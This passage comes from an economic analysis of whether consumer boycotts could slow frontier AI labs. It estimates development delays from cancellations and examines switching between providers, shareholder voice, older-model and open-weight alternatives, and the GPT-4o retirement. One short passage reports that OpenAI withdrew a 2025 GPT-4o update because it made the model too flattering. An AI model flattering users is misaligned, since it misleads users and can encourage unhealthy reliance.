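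| Cut in spending | Delay if spending doubles yearly | Delay if it triples | Delay if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 3 days | Just under 3 days |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 50% | 12 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |

The delay is shorter when spending grows faster, because the lab makes up the gap sooner. Anthropic's compute bill grew almost fourfold in the year to the first half of 2026, so the last column is closest to its recent growth.

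If OpenAI's spending fell by the same share as its revenue, ten million cancellations would delay it by 16 days if its spending were tripling every year, or 26 days if it were doubling. A million cancellations would delay it by about two days, and 100,000 by four to six hours. But a delay at OpenAI alone does not slow frontier development if Anthropic or Google releases a better model in the meantime. Ten million cancellations would equal 2 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, or a delay of about a week if spending were tripling every year.

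The same formula gives the size of boycott needed for a given delay. Delaying both labs by a month would require a cut of 8.7 per cent if spending triples every year. That is $10.3 billion of their combined revenue, or 43 million cancellations. If spending only doubles every year, 28 million cancellations would be enough for the same delay. A three-month delay with tripling would require about 118 million, more than the number of people who pay for ChatGPT.

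All of this is an illustration, and it depends on three assumptions:

- The cut persists. If customers come back after a year, spending returns to its old path and only the models trained in the meantime are late.
- The cut falls on training in proportion. A lab that loses 5 per cent of its revenue spends 5 per cent less on training.
- Investors do not fill the gap.

There is evidence against the second and third. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, so it could cover a loss of $2.4 billion a year by cutting that spending alone. It would probably also try hard to protect training. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic's compute cost two and a half times its revenue and investors' money made up the difference, so revenue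 was hardly limiting its spending.

The formula also overstates the delays for OpenAI, even if investors add no money to replace the lost revenue. OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its costs, so losing 10 per cent of that revenue would cut its total spending by less than 5 per cent. Its delays should therefore be about half as long as those above.

### Why the effect could be larger

The estimate assumes a lab can shrink smoothly by a few per cent. Both labs have taken on obligations that make this difficult. Anthropic's commitments of $895 billion equal 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and OpenAI's equal about 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds an estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments that Anthropic leaves out of its total. Most of this is not ordinary borrowing, but a contract that a company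 cannot cancel works much like a loan. One equipment lease alone will cost Anthropic about $25 billion a year for five years, more than a third of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Most of Anthropic's customers have made no such long-term promises. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns investors that if it misses certain payments, it could default on other agreements too and lose access to resources it needs. A company in that position might suddenly have to give up compute, and a boycott that pushed it there would cause far more delay than the formula predicts.

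Fixed costs also magnify the effect of a small drop in revenue on a company's operating loss. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If its revenue had been 10 per cent lower, it would have lost $1.7 billion in sales and saved perhaps $250 million on serving customers, so its operating loss would have been about $2 billion, three and a half times as large.

A company that is growing more slowly takes longer to make up revenue lost to a boycott. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third, according to Nolan. Anthropic would have made up a 10 per cent loss of revenue in 11 days at the second-quarter pace and in 25 days at the third-quarter pace. OpenAI's revenue was flat that autumn, so it would not have made up the loss at all.

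A boycott might also lower the growth rate itself, for example by making AI unfashionable among people who have not yet subscribed. The delay would then get longer every year. If a lab's spending grew by a factor of 2.9 a year instead of 3, the lab would be five weeks behind after three years, the same delay that a permanent 10 per cent cut would cause.

A boycott's effect could spread beyond one company through share prices. When news of OpenAI's flat revenue broke, Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 per cent in a day and the Nasdaq index of mostly technology companies fell 2.4 per cent, according to the Global Times' *“钱”途未卜？OpenAI增长卡壳引恐慌* (2026). Shares in memory-chip makers, energy companies and data-centre contractors fell too. Investors had priced these companies expecting frontier labs to turn their technology into lasting revenue. If lower share prices led suppliers to build less, every lab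 that relies on them would have less compute to rent in later years. A boycott could in principle cause such a fall, adding to its effect on the lab's own valuation.

But OpenAI was about $12.5 billion a year short of its own expectations, which is as much as 52 million people would withhold by cancelling, and the Senate hearing on Nvidia also contributed to the fall. A boycott of ten million people would have to come at a bad moment to cause a similar fall on its own. It would have increased OpenAI's existing shortfall by about a fifth.

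### Why the effect could be smaller

OpenAI has already absorbed a cash overrun much larger than most imaginable boycotts would cause. 虎嗅网 reports that the company expected to use 80 per cent more cash in 2026 than it had planned at the start of the year. The $20 billion overrun is more than eight times the revenue it would lose in a year from ten million cancellations. Yet in December OpenAI was preparing to release a new family of models for markets such as cybersecurity. At the 2026 rate, its $130 billion of cash would last nearly three years without new investment. That is a long time to sustain a boycott, although frontier labs plan models further ahead than one funding round.

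Anthropic has even more protection. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its $81 billion share sale. Tully calculates that in the first half of the year it also took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent on operations and equipment. Those reserves could cover the loss of ten million subscribers for decades. But Anthropic also has large commitments, and the $25 billion annual rent on that one lease would use up the reserves in about nine years.

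Lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. A boycott would remove the same amount over a quarter if ten million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 per cent, because customers used its models so much more. The comparison somewhat overstates how well Anthropic would withstand a boycott, because lower prices attract usage and a boycott does not, but it suggests how easily growth can hide a loss of this size.

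A fall in the share price may not change Anthropic's plans either. The co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to spend less on new models could sell their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise money, but they could not outvote the founders.

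Governments could also replace the money a lab lost to a boycott. A state that wanted frontier models for defence or industry could buy more from the lab, lend to it or guarantee its debts. A contract worth $240 million a year would make up for a million cancellations. Whether any government would do this is guesswork. It seems most likely if a boycott worked so well that a major lab was in danger of missing its payments, because the government would then have the most to lose by letting the lab fail.

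Capability may also be growing less dependent on money. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If AI systems make research faster, a lab can get more improvement from the compute it already has, so cutting its spending by a tenth would delay the next model by less than the five weeks in the table.

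## Do customers who leave one AI company reduce total demand or move it elsewhere?

Many customers who leave one AI company probably move their spending to another. Americans who pay for AI switch services often and show little loyalty to any one company, so a boycott of one lab is likely to send a good part of its lost revenue to the others. The estimate that a month's delay would take 43 million cancellations assumed that none of those people would then pay another frontier lab. If most of them did, the boycott would have to be several times larger to cause the same delay.

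### What card payments show about AI customers

The best evidence on paying customers comes from card records. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied 114 billion US card transactions by 174 million consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. A rarely used card is a poor guide to its owner's subscriptions, so the main analysis kept only months when a consumer made at least 20 transactions. That left 82 million consumers, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. The data came from the payments company Fiserv, which pays one of the researchers as a consultant, though that researcher states that Fiserv did not direct the work.

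The study estimates that 2.9 per cent of US consumers were paying OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI for AI in April 2026. OpenAI had by far the most customers, at 2.4 per cent of consumers, compared with 0.5 per cent for Anthropic. Bowley and Wadford's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found a similar rate among Bank of America's customers, around 3 per cent of households. PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) gives a higher figure, 4.5 per cent, but it was published in October, by which time more people may have subscribed.

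Most new subscribers stop paying within a year. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, and 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026) report these shares of first-time subscribers still paying:

| Time since first payment | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% | about 33% |

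Google kept the fewest customers of the four labs. 凤凰网 reports that it kept 25 per cent after a year, although Egan and colleagues give a range for the four labs that goes as low as 20 per cent. Netflix and Spotify kept about 70 per cent. Businesses seem to be steadier customers than consumers. Lisa cites a survey in which the median supplier of business software kept 91 per cent of its revenue from existing customers over a year, though that figure measures revenue rather than the number of customers.

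Many new subscribers would have left anyway, so a cancellation costs the company less than the full $240 a year. Averaged over the 12 months in the table, about 59 per cent of new ChatGPT subscribers are still paying, so someone who joins a boycott straight after subscribing withholds roughly $140 on average in the first year. Long-standing subscribers probably leave less often, so they would withhold more. A campaign could also hurt the company just by putting people off signing up, because it loses over half of its new customers within a year and has to keep replacing them.

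Card records leave out free users and enterprise accounts, and they may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores. In the survey behind *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 79 per cent of users on paid ChatGPT plans paid for it themselves, and the rest had it through an employer or school. Card records also don't show why a customer stopped paying. The customer may have given up AI altogether, dropped to the free tier, or got an account at work.

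### How many leavers go to a rival?

The diversion ratio is the share of customers leaving one product who move to a given rival. Suppose that 100 people cancel ChatGPT and 80 of them subscribe to Claude, Gemini or Grok at the same price. OpenAI loses 100 subscriptions, or $24,000 a year, but frontier AI companies as a whole lose only 20, or $4,800 a year. For the industry to lose 43 million subscriptions at that rate, 215 million people would have to cancel ChatGPT, more than twice the 100 million paying users that OpenAI announced for it in December 2026.

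Egan and colleagues modeled consumer demand to estimate how readily people substitute one service for another. 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between consumers' tastes for OpenAI and Anthropic, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If people leaving ChatGPT were no more interested in Claude than Americans in general, only about one in 200 would pay for it. Because the two tastes are so closely correlated, the real share is probably far higher.

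The model's price elasticity of demand is about −4.6, so a 10 per cent price rise, such as $2 on a $20 subscription, would lose about 46 per cent of paying users. If the figure describes one company raising its price while its rivals do not, as is usual in such models, many of those users would presumably switch to the rivals. But some would use a free tier or no service at all, and neither the elasticity nor the correlation shows what share would go to rivals (the diversion ratio).

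*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) allows a rough estimate from a small survey, which asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent. The reported percentages correspond to 30 people who would keep their plan, 15 who would downgrade, 14 who would switch to a competitor and 10 who would stop using AI tools entirely. Of the 24 who would leave, 58 per cent would go to a competitor. If all 15 downgraders moved to the free tier, 39 people would stop paying OpenAI, and 36 per cent of them would go to a competitor.

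On these figures, between 67 million and 103 million people would have to leave to withhold 43 million subscriptions. The sample is so small that the 58 per cent could easily have been 40 or 75, and people do not always do what they say in surveys. Some of the 14 might have chosen a competitor's free tier, which would bring the competitor no subscription revenue.

The diversion ratio, the share of lost customers who go to rivals, could be very different for a boycott than for a price rise. People annoyed by a price look for similar service for less money. Someone who objects to a particular OpenAI contract can go to a rival with a clear conscience, as many who moved to Claude in 2026 did, while someone who follows the French appeal pays no AI company. Organisers can therefore lower the ratio by asking people to leave every frontier lab. Fewer people would agree to this because it is a bigger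 sacrifice. But if 80 per cent of the people in an easier boycott switch to rivals, the stricter one withholds more demand as long as it attracts more than a fifth as many people.

Some customers pay for more than one service, which economists call multihoming. If a person who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude drops ChatGPT, the whole $240 leaves frontier AI, although that person will probably use Claude more. Free users also use more than one service. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Has a Loyalty Problem and Gemini Knows It* (2026) found that consumers who consider ChatGPT the best also use its competitors. But Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services has become less common as each service has gained the others' capabilities. A customer with one subscription who still wants a chatbot has to replace it, so the decline of multihoming probably raises the diversion ratio.

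### What switching does to the incentive to build

Customers who switch easily give labs a reason to build new models even when total demand is flat. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the rate at which people switched to it from other companies or renewed rose by about 25 per cent that month and 23 per cent the next. Anthropic also gained customers quickly after Claude 4.6 came out. By April 2026 its share of buyers had tripled since January, according to Faisal. Some of the new buyers may have been leaving ChatGPT in protest, but card payment data don't show why people switched.

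Suppose two labs have 50 million subscribers each, and a better model would win either of them 5 million from the other. At $240 a year per subscriber, releasing it would add $1.2 billion to that lab's annual revenue without raising the two labs' combined revenue. Economists call this business stealing. The other lab then has the same reason to release a better model, to win those customers back. This can lead companies to spend more on development than the growth of their market would justify.

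If a boycott removed a tenth of both labs' subscribers, the same release would win 4.5 million people, worth $1.08 billion. That is a tenth less revenue than without the boycott, but each lab would still have 45 million subscribers to defend. A boycott that only moved customers from one lab to the other would not reduce the revenue a release could win. It might speed up the next release, since the lab that lost customers would want them back.

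*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that four well-known models lost an average of 15 to 25 per cent of their share of revenue in the four weeks after a comparable rival was released. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the four, faced 74 such releases over its life. Some of the lost share may have gone to the same lab's newer model, and some might have been lost anyway. Still, a lab that paused alone would have good reason to expect its revenue to dwindle.

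*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper described by the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, uses app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little evidence that leading models took users directly from one another. These findings differ from the card study's but do not really contradict them, because most people who download a chatbot pay nothing and can keep the old one, while someone paying $20 a month has more reason to choose. But if launches also bring in newcomers who later subscribe, a boycott that kept newcomers away would reduce the reward for building AI.

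### Leakage to other buyers

Even when boycotters leave every frontier lab, their departure may lead other people to use more AI. Leakage is the part of a boycott's effect that this extra use cancels out. It is in addition to diversion, which concerns only what the boycotters themselves buy next.

The size of the leakage depends on two price elasticities, both taken here as positive numbers: e_s for supply and e_d for demand. Suppose that boycotters withdraw a small share b of all purchases and the price falls by a share x. Sellers then supply e_s × x less, and the remaining buyers take e_d × x more. The market balances again when these two changes add up to b, so x = b / (e_s + e_d). The total quantity falls by e_s × x, and so

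fall in quantity / purchases withdrawn = e_s / (e_s + e_d)

If the elasticities of supply (e_s) and demand (e_d) are equal, half of the boycott's effect survives. When a million people cancel their subscriptions, the lower price attracts half a million others. If supply is very elastic, nearly all of the effect survives. With e_s = 20 and e_d = 1, the fraction is 20/21, or 95 per cent. If sellers cannot change the quantity at all, e_s is zero and other buyers buy everything the boycotters give up.

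The supply of AI subscriptions looks very elastic. ChatGPT costs $20 a month whether or not a million people cancel, and anyone who wants it at that price can already have it, so the cancellations give nobody a new reason to subscribe.

Compute looks more like fixed supply, at least for a few months, because a lab cannot quickly get more chips or end its contracts for the ones it has. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI first introduced subscriptions to keep the site usable when computing power was short, rather than to raise revenue. OpenAI still rations compute by changing what a subscription includes, as it did in September 2026. If many people cancelled, it could relax those limits, effectively cutting the price for everyone who stayed. It could also sell the spare capacity to businesses or use it for training. People might then use almost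 as much AI as before. Over several years, a lab with fewer customers would order fewer chips, and leakage would shrink.

For slowing development, though, revenue matters more than how much AI people use. The quantity formula suits a boycott of meat, where each animal counts. Labs build new models with money, and leakage through a lower price does not bring all of the money back, because every remaining customer also pays less. Adding the fall in price to the fall in quantity gives

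fall in revenue / spending withdrawn = (1 + e_s) / (e_s + e_d)

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Purchases lost per 100 withdrawn | Revenue lost per $100 withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $100 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | $100 |
| 20 | 1 | 95 | $100 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | $50 |
| 1 | 2 | 33 | $67 |
| 20 | 2 | 91 | $95 |

When the demand elasticity is exactly 1, the remaining customers spend the same total whatever the price, so the labs lose everything the boycotters used to pay. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 for models sold through APIs. If demand for AI as a whole is similar, leakage would restore only a little of the lost revenue. The card study's elasticity of 4.6 would suggest much more leakage, but it probably includes people switching between services, so using it here would count diversion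 twice.

The exception is a lab with customers already waiting for capacity at the current price. It could sell them the capacity the boycotters had been using at the same price and lose nothing. Anthropic may have been close to this position in the third quarter of 2026, when it was renting expensive short-term compute, but a lab can't stay in this position for long if its customers keep leaving.

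### Would shareholders have more influence than customers?

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) used an economic model to compare three responses to a harmful company. Customers can boycott it, and investors can either sell their shares (divestment) or keep them and vote to change its policy. Boycotts and divestment are forms of exit, and voting is a form of voice.

In the model, every firm makes the same product and starts out polluting, which does harm h to the world. A firm can become clean at a fixed cost d, and society gains if h is greater than d. The harm is spread over so many people that nobody would act against it out of self-interest, but people may put some weight, λ, on the welfare of others. With a λ of 0.1, a person would give up $1 to give others more than $10 of benefit. Managers maximise their firm's market value, and investors own a small piece of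 every firm. Everyone knows how large the harm is and who has joined the boycott, and boycotters keep their promises.

Voting works well here because each shareholder bears little of the cost. The paper's example is the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Incineration would have cost $19 million and prevented $350 million of harm. A person with $500,000 invested across the US stock market would have owned about a hundred-millionth of DuPont and lost 19 cents. Anyone who cared even slightly about a net gain of $331 million to others would have voted for incineration. If most investors are like this, they win the vote, and those who voted against it must also pay their share.

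A boycotter gets no such contribution from everyone else. Boycotters buy only from clean firms, whose prices rise to cover the cost of cleaning up, while other consumers switch to the polluters' cheaper goods. If v is the share of consumers who boycott, N the number of firms and t the slope of the demand curve (how far the price must fall to sell one more unit), then

number of clean firms = vN − dv(1 − v)/t

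With 100 firms and d/t equal to 50, a boycott by 20 per cent of consumers leads 12 firms to clean up, not 20. If cleaning up costs four times as much, no firm changes until more than half of consumers have joined.

Few people may want to join a boycott, because each boycotter personally pays the higher price. In the model, nobody boycotts if the most caring consumer's λh is below three-quarters of d. With DuPont's figures, the threshold is a λ of about 0.04, which means being willing to give up 4 cents for each dollar of benefit to others. That doesn't require extreme altruism, but it is far more than a shareholder needs to vote the right way.

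The ranking reverses when most investors care only about their own money. They vote against any clean-up that costs them anything, and the minority cannot outvote them. The minority can still boycott or sell its shares without anyone's permission, and may persuade some firms to change, but not all of them, because the selfish majority will keep buying from polluters.

A boycott can also make society worse off. Each boycotter compares a personal loss with the harm avoided, and may join even when a firm would have to spend $100 to prevent $95 of harm. If everyone knows the true harm, this happens only under demanding conditions: the boycotters must value other people's welfare at more than three-quarters of their own, and more than half of all consumers must take part. But people disagree enormously about the harm from frontier AI, and those who overestimate it could join such a boycott while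 caring much less about others.

Shareholder voice is less effective at the frontier labs than in Broccardo and colleagues' model. They accept that engagement fails where one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook, or where a company is private. Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else on most matters, and OpenAI is still private, so small shareholders could be unable to change anything, however much they care. Large investors may have some influence when a lab needs their money, but that is closer to threatening exit than to voting.

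Exit is therefore the more available option, but not a strong one. In the model, boycotters can buy the same product from a clean firm, whereas a frontier lab that stopped developing more powerful models would soon be selling an inferior product and might lose much of its valuation. In the model's terms, d is very large, so a small boycott would probably change nothing. The labs also don't clearly fit the assumption that managers maximise market value, since an independent trust has power over Anthropic's board.

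Other assumptions hold better. The card study supports the idea that consumers see competing products as much the same, and the harm that worries many boycotters would affect people everywhere. The promise to stay away is more doubtful, because consumers can resubscribe without anyone noticing and a better model gives them a reason to. A large organisation can make a more credible commitment. When Unilever announced in 2020 that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year, anyone could check whether it had.

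Employees could boycott a lab too. Broccardo and colleagues argue that refusing to work for a harmful firm is more likely to succeed than a consumer boycott where skilled workers are harder to replace than customers. The leading researchers at a frontier lab seem to fit that description, although they would become easier to replace if AI systems did more of the research.

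## Would using older or open models withhold support from new ones?

The older-model boycott proposed in July 2025 would let people keep using AI, but only models that newer ones have superseded. It would withhold very little money, though it could reduce what a lab gains by releasing a better model. However, labs withdraw their old models, often within a year and a half. Open-weight models avoid this problem, but the best of them are far too large for a home computer.

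### The same $20 for an older model

Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and uses only old models gives OpenAI as much money as a subscriber who uses the newest. API customers don't save much by using older models either. Demirer and colleagues found that labs usually keep a closed model (one whose parameters they don't publish) at its launch price for as long as they sell it, and often charge a similar price for its successor. For example, Anthropic charged almost the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

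The better argument for an older-model boycott is that it could reduce the reward for releasing a better model as much as cancelling would. If a tenth of each of two labs' subscribers cancelled, either lab could win a tenth less business from the other by releasing a better model. The reduction would be the same if those people stayed subscribed but refused to move to any new model. However, they would still be paying the labs. If the two labs had 100 million subscribers between them, a tenth of those subscribers would pay $2.4 billion a year at $20 a month each.

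A new model has to earn its reward quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models, a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its first month on sale and about 96 per cent within a year, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. In that paper's calculation, a model repays its development cost if

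margin × M × R ≥ C

where C is the development cost, R is the model's annual rate of revenue about a month after launch, and the margin is the share of revenue left after serving costs. M is the model's lifetime revenue divided by R, with later revenue discounted. With a margin of 60 per cent and M between 0.53 and 0.65 years, R has to be 2.6 to 3.1 times C. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would need to be earning about $3 billion a year soon after launch. If boycotters kept a tenth of that revenue away, the same launch would repay only $900 million of development.

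This calculation counts only the new model's sales. A customer who stays on the same lab's old model still pays the lab, so the lab loses revenue only if the customer would otherwise have come from a rival.

### How businesses choose between new and old models

Many businesses already manage without the most capable models. In a December 2025 study, Demirer and colleagues used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They measured usage in tokens, the word fragments labs use to meter text, and scored models on an index combining eight tests. The best model scored above 0.7 by the end of 2025, but half of the tokens on OpenRouter went through models scoring 0.44 or less, and nine-tenths through models scoring about 0.6 or less.

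For many purposes, people could give up the most capable models without losing much. But the models they chose instead were cheap and new. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had been on sale that February. Most developers were already choosing not to use the most expensive models, but labs kept building them.

Staying with an old model is easiest in the uses that matter least to the labs, such as translation. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that a frontier model's share of programming work halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play in 29, while its share of translation does not measurably decline in the first year. Programming makes up half of the usage that OpenRouter classifies, and translation less than 1 per cent. Translation customers paid an average of only $0.17 per million tokens of input in late 2025, compared with $1.40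 for search engine optimisation.

A new model may also draw its customers mainly from the same company's older models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped while usage of competing models barely changed. Demirer and colleagues later found the same pattern for Claude 4 Sonnet. A boycotter who stayed on the older Claude would have kept paying Anthropic about the same price per token, so Anthropic would have lost almost no revenue.

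Those studies looked at the weeks around a release. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* attributes about four-fifths of the share a frontier model loses over a full year to newer models from rivals, and between a tenth and a third to its own maker's successors. These estimates come from different methods, so they can add up to more than 100%. A successor can take customers from the old model almost at once, but comparable rivals arrive more than once every two weeks and their effects accumulate. Over a year, someone who boycotts new models by staying with an older one is mostly turning down rivals' models. This makes it a little safer for the older model's maker not to release a new one.

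Open-weight models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with the same test scores, yet Demirer and colleagues put the open models' share of tokens at under 30 per cent, though in their data it peaked at 45 per cent in August 2025 before falling to 25 per cent by December. Businesses may have seen advantages in closed models that the tests didn't measure, or may have distrusted the open ones.

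Both figures have changed since. According to a technology investor's blog (Tunguz, 2026), the median open-weight frontier model in July 2026 was only about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was still about 90 per cent cheaper. Open-weight models had also grown to 69.1 per cent of the OpenRouter usage that Tunguz could classify as open or closed. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens, and its customers can change models very easily. Even so, usage there shifted heavily to open models while the frontier labs' spending kept rising.

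Low prices alone probably won't persuade many people to give up frontier models. Demirer and colleagues found a price elasticity just above 1, but they compared companies that rent out the same open-weight model. In *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, a comparison across different models showed that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. That comparison is crude, because better models tend to cost more, which hides some of the effect of price. But it suggests that an older-model boycott would need people who cared about its purpose.

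### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that OpenAI decided within 24 hours to bring it back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI retired the model again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

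Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o used the hashtag #keep4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 of their posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026. Many users valued the way of working or the relationship they had built with GPT-4o, and doubted that newer models could adequately replace it. They were not trying to slow AI development, so Keep4o was not an older-model boycott in the sense proposed in 2025. But it gives a good idea of how a lab responds when customers insist on an old model.

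The protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, and OpenAI used what it learned from it to improve the newer models. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it wrote that feedback from the model's users had "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", which had more personality settings and better support for creative work. Those improvements gave OpenAI less reason to keep the old model.

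OpenAI's other reason for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted. In December 2026 about one in twelve ChatGPT users was paying. If the proportion was similar in January, roughly 1 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o were doing so, which might still have been too few for OpenAI to keep it.

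OpenAI does look at usage by model, but in this case it used the information to design new models and decide when to drop an old one. Nothing in its explanation suggests that it considered building fewer. A boycotter who used an older model without giving a reason would probably look like any other customer who disliked the upgrade, and a lab would naturally respond by making a better upgrade. Business customers' lukewarm reaction to GPT-6.2 in late 2026 did not deter OpenAI either, and within weeks it was preparing another family of models. But these are public decisions by one company, and labs may use the same data differently when they set their research budgets.

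ChatGPT users who chose an older model did not always get it. Wu reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the service could switch users to another model mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model they had picked.

Someone worried about AI safety might also have mixed feelings about staying with GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update because it made the model too flattering, and later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance.

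### How far behind can a boycotter stay?

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it moved users' existing conversations to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). A boycotter who had gone back only to GPT-5.1 lost that model too on 11 March 2026, less than four months after its release in November 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and the model's fans complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

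Old models last longer in the API. OpenAI shut down old versions of GPT-4 and its o1 model there only in October 2026 (Batista, 2026, *Fim de uma era*). According to OpenAI's published schedule for developers, GPT-5 leaves the API on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, and GPT-4o leaves on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though it gave only three for GPT-4o. Some customers can arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. That may be an option for a large organisation, but hardly for someone with a $20 subscription.

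Other labs do much the same. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* calculates a median service life of 16 months across 141 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Google's median was the shortest at 10 months, and OpenAI's the longest at 18. By the time a lab announces a shutdown date, the typical model has already earned 88 per cent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

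Boycotters who depend on a lab's own old models can stay only about a year behind, because the lab eventually retires them. They refuse each new model when it comes out and start using it after a newer one has replaced it. This delays their demand for it but doesn't eliminate it, unless they leave the lab when their last old model is retired. Customers can sometimes delay a retirement, as GPT-4o's users did, but the lab decides which old models remain on sale.

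### What it takes to run an open-weight model

A lab cannot withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. For an open-weight model, the main question is whether the user's computer has enough memory to hold the parameters. In a common format each parameter takes two bytes. Users can compress a model to about half a byte per parameter, usually at some cost in accuracy. That gives these approximate requirements, before adding memory for the conversation itself:

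| Model | Parameters | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 470 GB | 118 GB |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 1,950 GB | 488 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

A good laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can run the small model. Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, barely fits on a specialist desktop computer with 128 gigabytes, which costs thousands of dollars. Few households could run Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, because even when compressed it needs more than 40 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card.

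Renting is much cheaper. Many companies host open-weight models and charge by the token, so the user needs only an ordinary computer. By mid-2026, a model about as good as the original GPT-4 cost $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 three years earlier, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*. At that price, a heavy user who used 10 million tokens a month would pay $4, a fifth of the price of a ChatGPT subscription.

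*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts offering the same model differed in speed, error handling and the amount of text the model could take in at once. Some hosts have close ties to frontier labs. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent out open-weight models through their clouds, so a boycotter who wants to avoid those companies would have to choose an independent host.

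How much the user gives up depends on the task. In 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put the performance gap between open models and the best closed ones at 3 per cent. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether AI agents can complete jobs on a computer. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.4 per cent of the tasks and the best open model on 67.9 per cent, so the open model failed nearly twice as often. The user who made the 2025 proposal mainly wanted a better way to look things up for research, and a rented open model would probably have been good enough for that. A programmer who relies on agents would lose much more.

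### Who benefits when people use open models?

Switching from a closed model to an open one takes a lot of money away from frontier labs. Mozilla found that open models accounted for about a third of AI usage but only 4 per cent of revenue. On those figures, the average token from an open model brings in about a twelfth as much as one from a closed model, and some of that goes to the host rather than the model's maker. Someone who runs the model at home pays the maker nothing, although buying a powerful computer to do so adds to the demand for chips.

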